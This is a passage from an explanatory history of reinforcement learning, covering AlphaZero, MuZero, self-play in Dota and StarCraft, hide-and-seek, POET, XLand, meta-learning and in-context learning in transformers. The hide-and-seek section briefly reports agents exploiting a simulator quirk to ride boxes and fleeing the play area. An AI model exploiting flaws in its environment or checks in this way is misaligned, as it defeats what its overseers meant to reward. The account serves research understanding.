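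| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) |
| Won, drawn, lost | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that people had refined by hand over years. Many people were impressed that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after only four hours of training, but 5,000 TPUs were generating games in that time. One TPU would have needed more than two years to generate as many. The match conditions also drew complaints, partly because a fixed minute per move gave Stockfish no chance to manage its time. DeepMind later ran a 1,000-game match under tournament time controls, and AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

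AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. But it needed the exact rules to work out which position would follow each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced those rules with a learned model.

MuZero consists of three functions. The first converts what the agent has observed into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an imagined action and returns a new hidden state and a predicted reward. The third predicts a policy and a value from a hidden state. Using these functions, the search can look ahead entirely inside the model.

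For training, the program takes a recorded stretch of play, feeds the first observation and the next five real actions into the model, and compares its predictions at each step with the rewards received, the probabilities found by the search and the returns. The hidden state does not need enough information to redraw the screen. It can omit the background color, for example, if that does not affect rewards or good moves, so the model has much less to predict.

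MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Atari, its median score over 57 games was 2,041% of the human tester's. It scored 999,977 points in Seaquest, where the first DQN had scored 1,705. But it scored below the human tester in six games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where it scored zero. The median does not reflect how low these scores were.

Planning also helped less in Atari than in Go. MuZero played Go better the longer it searched, up to at least ten seconds per move, but its Atari scores stopped rising at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that the learned model was less accurate for Atari. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), an agent first succeeded in all 57 Atari games in 2020. It used a meta-controller, an extra component that adjusted how much the agent explored.

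### A general algorithm is not a general agent

A general algorithm can learn many tasks if someone runs it on each of them. A general agent can do many tasks itself, and ideally uses what it knows to pick up new ones. DeepMind had made great progress on general algorithms:

| Program | Learned from human games? | Rules used for looking ahead | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | No | None, as it did not search | 49 Atari games |
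| AlphaGo | Yes | Exact rules | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Exact rules | Go |
| AlphaZero | No | Exact rules | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero | No | A learned model, plus the legal moves in the current position | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games |

None of these programs was a general agent. MuZero needed a separate training run for each of its 60 games, starting from random weights each time, so nothing it learned in one game helped it with another. AlphaZero's chess network could not process a Go position. Its input was an 8-by-8 board and its output covered 4,672 encoded moves, while the Go network used a 19-by-19 board and 362 moves.

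The algorithm also needed a suitable environment. AlphaZero required a perfect simulator because its search tried hundreds of continuations before every move. DQN and MuZero did not need one for planning, but they had to play an enormous amount. In MuZero's case this was 20 billion frames, or over ten years of nonstop play at normal speed. Training this way is practical only if play takes few resources and a mistake leads to nothing worse than a restart.

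All of them also relied on a clear score. The rules of Go determine who won, and an Atari game counts its own points, so no person had to judge millions of attempts. Rewards still had to come often enough for the agent to find them, as Montezuma's Revenge showed. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues wrote that their approach was "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see everything.

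### Would the recipe extend to everything?

Many people expected reinforcement learning to work beyond Go, and they had a good argument. In the 1990s, the program TD-Gammon learned superhuman backgammon through self-play. Attempts to repeat this in chess and Go did less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice make a program explore. Two decades later, deep networks and faster computers had overcome this supposed limit. The claim in 2017 that reinforcement learning worked only in Go therefore resembled the earlier claim about backgammon, which had proved wrong.

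The order of DeepMind's results was even more persuasive. Researchers first removed human games, then hand-made inputs, then settings specific to Go, then the rules from the search, and the programs became stronger or more widely applicable. If this continued, researchers might be able to remove the remaining requirements too. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported that the computer scientist Satinder Singh, whose commentary accompanied the AlphaGo Zero paper, saw evidence that reinforcement learning could do much better than systems relying on human expertise. Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* went further, stating that independence from human knowledge "removes a primary limit on how smart machines can become".

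Monte Carlo tree search was also a practical precedent, since it was invented for Go and later spread to scheduling and other planning problems. In their AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues hoped for human-level performance in "other seemingly intractable artificial intelligence domains", and the MuZero team hoped to extend its method to real-world problems that have no perfect simulator.

The best reason for doubt was that all the games offered almost unlimited practice and automatic scoring. Go, chess and Breakout have very different rules, so success in all of them was strong evidence that the algorithm didn't depend on particular rules. But adding another Atari game would not have tested whether it could learn without those two advantages. Management lacks the first, because nobody can run a company a million times for practice, and essay writing lacks the second, because there is no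 agreed score for a good essay. MuZero planned without being given the rules, but it still practiced in a simulator that supplied its rewards.

The same conditions allowed AlphaGo Zero to learn without drawing on thousands of years of human Go. It could generate millions of games and determine with certainty who had won each one. A program trained without anything people had written about medicine would have no comparable way to acquire that knowledge.

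By the end of 2019, the evidence justified expecting superhuman results on many more tasks that had a fast simulator and a reliable score. Expecting general intelligence also required assuming either that researchers could turn most of what people do into such tasks, or that an agent trained on enough of them would apply its skills to new tasks. DeepMind and OpenAI tested the second possibility with self-play in team games and simulated physical worlds.

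## Self-play and open-ended worlds as a route to generality

An agent that practices enough different tasks might learn to handle new ones, but somebody has to supply the tasks. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind called this the "problem problem" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). Researchers there and elsewhere were building 3D training worlds by hand, which takes about as much labor as designing video games. An agent stops improving once it has learned everything its worlds require.

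They illustrated this with a solitaire game on a Go board, in which the player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who places white stones, turns the game into Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

Leibo and his co-authors hoped to get tasks from what they called an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that arises because agents keep adapting to one another. If one agent wins by always attacking on the left, its opponent learns to defend the left. The first agent then has to find another attack, which gives the opponent a new problem. No designer has to write these tasks, and they get harder as the players get better.

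Sutskever had made much the same argument in his 2017 email about self-play as a path to AGI. Leibo and colleagues added a precedent from biology, in which early photosynthesizing organisms filled the atmosphere with oxygen and many later species evolved to depend on it.

For this process to produce general intelligence, the challenges have to stay new, and the skills have to be useful outside the game that produced them. Leibo and his co-authors had doubts about even the first condition. They answered "Perhaps not" to the question of whether autocurricula would generate enough variety, and suggested that humans had avoided repeating the same challenges only because their cultures retain so much knowledge.

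### OpenAI Five

OpenAI tried self-play on a very large scale in Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting system, OpenAI Five. A game lasts about 45 minutes and requires about 20,000 decisions, compared with about 150 moves in Go. Each team sees only part of the map, and a hero has 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions at a typical step.

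Five copies of one 159-million-parameter network controlled the five heroes. The network played 80% of its training games against its current version and the rest against older versions. Winning was too rare a signal to learn from alone, so the developers also rewarded actions such as collecting resources, and subtracted whatever the other side earned.

Training lasted ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. (One petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day by a machine running at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) OpenAI calculated that the agent played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota. Reusing data from each game could not make up for playing fewer games, because early in training, using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning.

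On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. Over four days that month, it also played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them. Excluding the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, it won 99.0%.

But OpenAI had simplified the game. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five supported only 17, and the matches excluded items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy. The network also received the state of the game all at once, as lists of numbers, whereas a person has to click around the map to see the same information.

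The strongest evidence for the method was how far ahead OpenAI Five could learn to plan. Its discount factor gave it a horizon of about three minutes of game time, and it won more often when the researchers extended that horizon to between six and twelve minutes. It used a standard policy-gradient method on a huge scale, although many people had expected such long delays between action and reward to require a new kind of algorithm.

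Berner and colleagues suggested that the same methods could solve any continuous zero-sum game between two teams if hundreds of thousands of copies of the game can run in parallel. This would include many games but little of the work people do.

### AlphaStar's league

Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always trains against its latest version will move from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, so the agent seems to improve forever, but it only repeats the same three moves.

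One remedy is to train the agent against all its earlier versions. Against an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors, every choice wins a third of the time, so the agent gains nothing by switching. But in a complex game, the agent may have thousands of past versions, most of them too weak to be worth playing against.

DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, used a more selective method. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, described a league with three kinds of agent:

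- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races (its playable factions), trained against the whole league and most often met the opponents that beat them.
- Three main exploiters trained only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

Each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league, so if an exploiter found a trick that worked, the main agents kept facing it until they could beat it. The exploiters did not have to be good all-round players, and the training program periodically reset them so that they would search for other tricks. The league produced almost 900 players in 44 days. Recent players largely dominated earlier ones, which suggests that the league had mostly avoided cycles.

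Self-play did not solve exploration, though. An agent that fights well with ground units will usually do worse if it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly. To discover that aircraft are worth having, it would have to stumble on thousands of suitable actions in a row. AlphaStar's agents therefore started by imitating human games. According to *Autonomous maneuver decision-making method based on reinforcement learning*, a paper on air combat, there were 971,000 such games, from the top 22% of players. During reinforcement learning, the agents also received rewards for following human strategies and a penalty for moving too far from the imitation network's choices.

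Imitation alone produced an agent that ranked above 84% of human players. After league training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% and reached Grandmaster level with all three races. It played the full game, with limits on how fast it could act. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the agent was the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game.

AlphaStar played these matches under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues noted that the results therefore don't directly measure how well it would perform against someone who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses. In Dota, where the public knew they were playing OpenAI Five, 29 teams won a total of 42 games against it.

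### Hide-and-seek

Strategies for Dota and StarCraft have little to do with the physical world. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues put competing agents in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps, hoping the agents would learn skills closer to human ones.

One to three hiders played against one to three seekers. At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of the game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but received no reward for doing so.

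| New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase, hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | About 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | Later |

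The researchers had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps. Agents could ride boxes only because of a quirk in the simulator, which let an agent standing on a box and holding it push both itself and the box along. The agents were good at finding such flaws. Some hiders fled the play area behind boxes, and the designers penalized agents that went too far outside it.

This is good evidence that competition can produce several rounds of invention from a very simple reward. But Baker and colleagues acknowledged that the game would probably never produce a seventh round, because its boxes and ramps allow a limited number of strategies.

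To test whether the skills were useful for anything else, they trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks in the same simulator, and compared them with agents starting from random weights and agents that had practiced by seeking out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at counting boxes that had disappeared behind a wall.

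The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Hiders had built shelters in millions of games, yet they learned this task slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch. Baker and his co-authors suspected that the network's skills were too entangled with one another to reuse separately in other tasks.

### Evolving the world along with the agent

A few months before the hide-and-seek results, Jeff Clune of Uber AI Labs had given a general reason to expect such a limit. In self-play, the opponent is the only part of the world that changes. Clune (2019) argued in *AI-GAs* that no amount of self-play at Go, Dota or virtual soccer would produce an agent that can drive or write poetry.

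Clune's alternative was an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn as much as possible of what researchers usually design by hand. Its three parts were learning the network's architecture, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the environments. He considered the third part the hardest and the least studied.

Clune supported the idea with the history of computer vision, where researchers had spent decades designing detectors for edges and textures until networks that learned their own features outperformed those detectors. He also pointed out that evolution had produced general intelligence in this way, starting from very simple organisms. But evolution used an enormous amount of computation, and Clune was unsure whether computers would become powerful enough before researchers built general AI by hand.

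It is also unclear what a world-generating program should aim for. Rewarding it for producing intelligent agents would not help early on, because every agent would score zero, just as bacteria would if someone tried to breed them for intelligence using IQ tests. Clune instead suggested favoring worlds that are neither too easy nor too hard, and in which skills from earlier worlds help an agent learn faster.

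He had already worked on a small version of this. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, evolved obstacle courses together with two-legged simulated walkers. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeats three operations:

1. It copies a course whose walker already scores at least 200 and randomly changes the copy, for example by adding a gap or making a stump taller. It keeps the new course only if a copy of the old walker scores between 50 and 300 on it.
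2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker if a visitor does better.

The score limits in the first step reject courses that are too hard or too easy to learn from. Swapping walkers helps when one has a bad habit that more practice on the same course won't fix, because a walker from another course may have learned a better way to move.

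To test whether walkers needed to train on other courses first, Wang and his co-authors took three difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same learning method. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 required to solve a course. These walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because the scoring deducted 100 points for a fall and almost nothing for standing still. Gradually raising the difficulty toward a chosen course also failed on the hardest courses.

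POET could keep generating new courses, but only from gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. Clune acknowledged that it could never produce a door or a game of chess. The follow-up paper *Enhanced POET* (2020) also said that the original still had trouble balancing creativity with optimization.

### XLand

DeepMind's XLand combined generated worlds with competing agents. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues built each XLand task from a world, a game and the other players. A program assembled the world from 3D tiles, then added cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colors. They defined the games in a small language of conditions, such as holding an object, seeing a player or standing on a certain floor.

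A goal could combine these conditions, for example "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent". The reward at each step was

r = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ

where φᵢⱼ is 1 if condition j of option i holds and 0 if it does not. The minimum requires every condition of an option to hold, and the maximum lets any one option count. Hide-and-seek takes just two goals in this language: one player has to see the other, who has to stay unseen.

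The agent received its goal as an input, so one network could play all the games. It did not see its reward, and had to judge from the screen whether it had reached the goal.

Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to be useful for training. Before using a task, the program therefore ran the agent on it ten times, along with a player that acted at random. It kept the task only if the random player did badly and the agent usually beat that player but seldom scored highly.

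Early agents also had a reason to avoid touching anything, because moving an object might undo a goal they had unknowingly met. The researchers therefore spent the first two of five generations rewarding the agent for reaching its goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again. Without these measures, an agent starting from scratch learned nothing useful.

Each of the final agents had trained for about 200 billion steps, or some 850 years at normal speed. They earned some reward in every held-out test task that a human could have solved, including tasks unlike any they had practiced. This was much stronger evidence of generality than anything from Dota or StarCraft, although an agent met this standard if it earned reward on just one of a task's 900 steps.

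The tasks that the researchers designed by hand are a better measure. The agent averaged 39% of the highest conceivable reward on them without any practice, and 77% after 30 minutes of further training. An agent trained from scratch for 30 minutes averaged 9% and got no reward on most tasks. Broad training in XLand therefore gave the agent a useful head start on new XLand tasks, whereas training on hide-and-seek had mostly failed to do this for new tasks in its own simulator.

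In one test, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp, a situation that never occurred in training. It threw objects around until a slab happened to land against the upper floor, froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues could not tell whether it had been looking for a ramp or simply tended to throw things when nothing else worked. The agent failed when it needed to build several ramps. It also walked into a chasm and got stuck, because none of its training worlds contained a place it couldn't leave.

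DeepMind later used XLand to train an agent that improved at a new task within a few attempts.

### Partners, simulators and designers

In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play can find a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, which protects an agent even against opponents it has never met. In a cooperative game, an agent that works well with copies of itself can still fail with an unfamiliar partner. For example, two copies of an agent might learn to pass each other in a corridor by keeping right, but either would get in the way of an oncoming agent that had learned to keep left.

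XLand's agents showed a related weakness. In one task, the agent's goal was to get another player onto a particular floor, and the other player's goal was to stay near the agent. The agent only had to walk there, but it never tested how the other player would respond. It learned to lead the other player only after 30 minutes of practice on that task.

How well a skill transfers also depends on how much the new environment has in common with the old one. Every XLand task had the same controls, the same kinds of objects and nearly the same physics. Clune, who had called his approach "a bet on learning in simulated worlds", expected a truly general AI trained in a simulator to adapt to the real world by itself, because learning quickly in new environments is part of being general. That may be true, but the argument doesn't apply to agents that are only partly general, and every agent trained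 so far was at most partly general.

Autocurricula also required more human work than the idea suggested. OpenAI's researchers used their knowledge of Dota to devise extra rewards. In hide-and-seek, apparently minor choices, such as the minimum number of long boxes, could greatly increase the training required. POET and XLand generated their own tasks, but people had decided what those tasks could contain. The problem problem became how to design the generator, and nobody knew how to design one whose tasks would eventually include medicine or law.

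### Generated worlds and language models

In 2019, Clune had suggested getting around this by giving the program that generates environments access to the internet, so it could draw on videos, textbooks and other things people had made. Later systems got much of this material through pretraining.

DeepMind's Genie models learn from video to generate worlds that a user can move around in. Genie 3, announced in August 2025, creates a 3D world from a written description and updates it in real time as the user moves. Nobody has to build the world or program its physics. But the world stays consistent for only a few minutes and, unlike an Atari game, doesn't come with a reliable score.

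DeepMind has tested its SIMA 2 agent in such worlds as well as in commercial video games. SIMA 2 uses the language model Gemini, so it starts with a great deal of knowledge about objects and instructions. In NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, who co-wrote the 2011 proposal to measure intelligence with games, called the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system on multiple games had not succeeded. He was open to its potential for robots, but said the real world is "both harder and easier than video games".

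Self-play has also returned in the training of language models. In Absolute Zero, a method that researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere published in 2025, one model invents programming puzzles and tries to solve them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. The reward for inventing a puzzle is 1 minus the model's average success rate at solving it, or zero if the model always fails or always succeeds. A puzzle that the model solves in two out of eight attempts earns 0.75. Like POET's score limits, this reward is meant to find tasks that are difficult but still learnable. Absolute Zero used no puzzles written by people, but its model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code.

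## Agents that learn to learn, and in-context learning

In XLand, half an hour of further training roughly doubled the agent's score on unfamiliar tasks. That training changed the network's weights, which is a slow way to learn. Two groups had proposed a faster method, meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), in November 2016. It trains a network on many related tasks until the network can learn a new task with its weights fixed.

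In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) pointed out that an agent needed almost 40 days of nonstop play to master one Atari game, while DeepMind's human tester had practiced for two hours. They thought this was mainly because the agent started every game without prior knowledge. Their team, from OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, included Sutskever. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) at DeepMind described almost the same method.

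Both groups used a recurrent network, which has a memory because it passes some of its activations (the numbers it computes while running) to the next step. At each step, the network received its previous action and the resulting reward along with the usual observation.

### Two loops in a game with two arms

The simplest test was a bandit problem, named after slot machines. In one version that Wang and colleagues used, one of two arms gives 1 point with 90% probability, and the other with 10%. Suppose a game lasts 100 pulls, and the better arm is chosen at random before each game.

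The slow outer loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights over thousands of games to raise the total reward per game. A network that pulls at random earns 50 points on average. Learning to prefer the left arm doesn't help, because the left arm is the bad one in half the games. Staying with an arm after a reward and switching after a miss raises the average to 82. Keeping a tally of all the results raises it to about 89, close to the 90 that a player who knew the good arm in advance would earn. The outer loop therefore pushes the weights toward something like a tally, although nobody has programmed one.

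The fast inner loop takes place within a single game. The weights stay the same and only the activations change. A game might begin like this:

| Pull | Arm | Reward | Probability that left is the good arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | | | 50% |
| 1 | Left | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | Left | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | Right | 0 | 90% |
| 4 | Left | 1 | 99% |

The last column gives the correct probability after each pull. The network may not compute this number, but its activations have to track something similar for it to choose well. On the third pull, a miss on the right arm is evidence for the left one, because exactly one arm is good. The network can learn to use this fact because it holds in every training game. The program clears the activations before the next game, so the network starts again at 50%.

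Wang and colleagues froze the networks' weights after training and tested the networks on new games, where they still improved from pull to pull. When the researchers removed the reward from the input, the networks did no better than chance, which showed that they had been learning from their rewards.

### How the learned procedures compared

Statisticians have studied bandits for decades, so both groups had strong opponents to test against. The UCB method picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout for each arm from its current beliefs and picks the highest. The Gittins index is optimal for unrelated arms if the game never ends and later rewards count for less. Duan and colleagues gave every arm its own random payout probability and measured the average total reward:

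| Game | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² did as well as the best methods in short games, partly because most of those methods were designed for long ones, but it fell behind in the longest game. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method, and it performed as well as that method. The network could therefore represent a better procedure than the one the outer loop had found.

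They also tried small mazes, in which the agent had two attempts to reach the same hidden target. Successful attempts took 52 steps on average the first time and 39 the second. Sometimes the agent forgot where the target was and searched for it again.

Wang and colleagues were more interested in procedures that suit a particular kind of task. In one game, one of ten arms paid 5 points and the other nine paid 1. An eleventh arm paid at most 1 point, but the exact amount revealed which arm paid 5. With five pulls, trying the ten arms one by one earns 11 points on average, while pulling the eleventh arm first earns over 20. The network learned to pull it first, giving up some immediate reward for information. UCB and Thompson sampling can't do this, because they treat the arms as unrelated.

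Because of this specialization, networks trained on linked arms also did worse on unrelated arms than networks trained on unrelated ones. A learned procedure contains assumptions about its training tasks that may be wrong for other tasks. It can also differ from the algorithm that produced it, a possibility that later became a worry in arguments about AI risk.

One test was adapted from a 1949 experiment with monkeys. The agent saw two unfamiliar images, one of which always brought a reward and the other a penalty. It had to guess on the first trial, but a trained agent could choose correctly from the second trial on. Even with the best design and settings, only 43% of training runs reached this level.

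Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that the brain has the same two loops. In their theory, learning driven by the neurotransmitter dopamine slowly adjusts connections in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions. Activity in that region then runs a second, faster learning procedure. The theory could explain how animals learn from a single result. The monkey test shows that such a mechanism can produce animal-like behavior, but others might too.

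### The same structure in GPT-3

GPT-3 had a similar ability, although nobody had given it rewards or designed tasks for it. If a user wrote a few words with stray symbols in them, such as "h.o!u-s/e", each followed by the clean version, GPT-3 could often clean up the next word. Its weights did not change, so it had picked up the task from its input alone, which is called in-context learning.

OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* described its method as most similar in structure to RL², with pretraining on text as the outer loop and reading the prompt as the inner loop.

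Training a network to predict text can produce this ability because a text often contains patterns of its own. Suppose a web page lists thirty products, and every price ends in 95 cents. Other shops price things differently, so the network can predict the later prices well only by picking up the pattern from the earlier ones. Training on many such pages favors weights that do this, much as training on many bandit games favors weights that keep a tally.

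Learning in the inner loop was easier for GPT-3 than for RL² in one respect, because the user supplied correct examples. An RL² agent had to discover which actions worked, sometimes giving up reward to do so. But RL² could adapt only to tasks like those its designers had generated. Ordinary text contains a very wide range of tasks, from translation to arithmetic, so it gave GPT-3 the variety that researchers had been trying to build into simulated worlds.

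It's less clear how much GPT-3 learned from a prompt. On a set of trivia questions, it got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The examples could hardly have taught it the answers to other questions, so they must mostly have helped it use what it already knew. The OpenAI team left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks or recognized ones from its training.

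### What a transformer computes

Researchers can invent a new rule for every prompt so that a model can't succeed just by recognizing a rule from its training. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) did this with random linear functions. Each prompt listed pairs of inputs and outputs, and the transformer had to predict the output for a new input.

Different learning methods can give different predictions on such a test. Suppose the examples are x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4, and the task is to predict y for x = 3. Least squares, which finds the best-fitting line through zero, gives y = 2x and predicts 6. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train neural networks, starts from the line y = 0 and moves toward y = 2x. With a step size of 0.05, it predicts 3 after one step and 4.5 after two.

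*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) proved that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out a step of gradient descent while it processes a prompt. The researchers then trained transformers on random linear functions. A 16-layer transformer's predictions were close to those of least squares and much further from those of a single gradient step. The researchers also found signs of the function's coefficients in the activations, which suggests that the network estimated the function before applying it.

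Researchers still disagree about the exact method transformers use to learn in context. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) found strong evidence of gradient descent in simplified transformers, and of a faster variant in deeper ones. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argued for a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the error and needs fewer steps.

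All these transformers had trained only on such problems. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), Dai, Sun and colleagues argued that reading examples has much the same effect on a language model as training on them. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi compared the two in the language model LLaMa-7B and found that they changed its outputs in different ways. GPT-3 can, however, fit new numerical rules. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), it did as well as a standard statistical method, and it improved further after seeing several such problems in the same prompt. So there is good evidence that small transformers run learning algorithms and that language models can learn simple rules from a prompt, but much less evidence that language models do this by gradient descent.

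Good results don't show which method a network uses. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that had learned to name the best arm of a bandit from a record of earlier pulls. In theory, such a transformer would behave like Thompson sampling if it had unlimited training data. The trained transformers earned almost as much reward as Thompson sampling, but their choices depended on the order of the pulls in the record, which wouldn't affect a correct calculation.

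### Learning from records of learning

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, combined the two approaches at DeepMind. They used prediction to train an agent that learns by trial and error:

1. They trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent on each of many tasks and recorded everything it did, from its first clumsy attempts to its last.
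2. They trained one transformer to predict the next action in these records from the observations, actions and rewards that came before.
3. They gave the transformer a new task, with its weights fixed and its own history as input.

The agents in the records improve over time, so the transformer learns to predict actions that are slightly better than the ones it has just seen. When it continues its own history this way, it improves too.

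In one environment, the agent had 20 steps per attempt to find an invisible goal on a 9-by-9 grid, starting each time from the center. The transformer explored until it found the goal, then went back to it on later attempts. Its input had to cover two to four attempts for it to learn this well. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed, since an expert already knows where the goal is and never searches for it.

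The transformer could also learn faster than the agents it had imitated. In one experiment, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth attempt from the records, so each remaining attempt reflected ten more attempts of practice than the one before it. The transformer learned to improve by similarly large steps from one attempt to the next.

Memorized solutions can't explain these results. In a bandit test, the odd-numbered arms usually gave higher rewards during training and the even-numbered ones during testing, yet the transformer adapted almost as well as the hand-designed method it had imitated. The main obstacle was that several attempts had to fit into the transformer's input, and in most environments of interest a single attempt is already long. The method also requires agents that have already learned each training task the slow way. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) tries to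 improve learning from poor records by having the transformer estimate values as well as predict actions.

### AdA and human timescales

In 2023, DeepMind applied meta-RL on a much larger scale. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* introduced AdA, short for "adaptive agent", which trained in a new version of XLand where each task could have its own rules for combining objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they came close together, leaving a purple cube behind. The agent often couldn't see all the rules and had to experiment.

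Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and AdA kept its memory when the world was reset between attempts. In one test task, putting the wrong pair of objects together made them disappear, and the agent could no longer complete the task in that attempt. AdA tried different combinations in its early attempts. After finding the right one, it collected the objects more and more efficiently. After eight attempts, it did almost as well as a version that had been trained further on the test tasks.

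The DeepMind team compared AdA with people on 30 new hand-designed tasks. Both improved over several attempts, and AdA improved at least as quickly as the people did. The comparison is rough because the human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in XLand. AdA did better on some tasks that required precise control.

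The "human timescale" covers only the time AdA takes to learn a new task. Before the test, AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, or about 420 years at normal speed. People also bring years of experience to a new game, so the comparison has some basis, but they gained that experience outside XLand. AdA showed that an agent can learn a task within minutes after enough practice on related ones, but not that practice in XLand helps with anything outside it.

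AdA also depended on the transformer architecture and large-scale training, both familiar from language models. A transformer could adapt to these tasks, but a plain recurrent network like the one in RL² could not. Larger models adapted better, as did models trained on 25 billion different tasks instead of 200 million. The largest version had 533 million parameters, about 0.3% as many as GPT-3.

### Rewards in a prompt

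A language model can also receive rewards in its prompt. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a question, scored the answer, and included all earlier answers and scores in the next prompt. They instructed the model to try something new or build on its best answers. In one puzzle, which required combining four numbers to make 24, GPT-4.1's answers improved over repeated attempts, and performance dropped when the researchers left out the scores. They concluded that language models can do reinforcement learning within a prompt.

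Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by giving models false scores. In programming and simulated science tasks, models improved about as much with random scores or no scores as with true ones. Even when good answers got low scores and bad answers got high ones, models did much better than they did with no record of earlier attempts.

In a second experiment, six models solved programming problems with the same five earlier answers in the prompt, labelled with true, random or reversed scores. The models did better with the true scores than with both the random and the reversed ones in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. In another 133, the earlier answers helped but the true scores had no such advantage, and in the other 213 the model did not improve at all.

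Kwon and colleagues concluded that the models mostly imitate what is in the prompt. In one test, adding earlier answers to the prompt, even without scores, raised the share of new answers that repeated an earlier one from 16% to 34%. A prompt full of failed attempts may therefore lead a model to repeat them.

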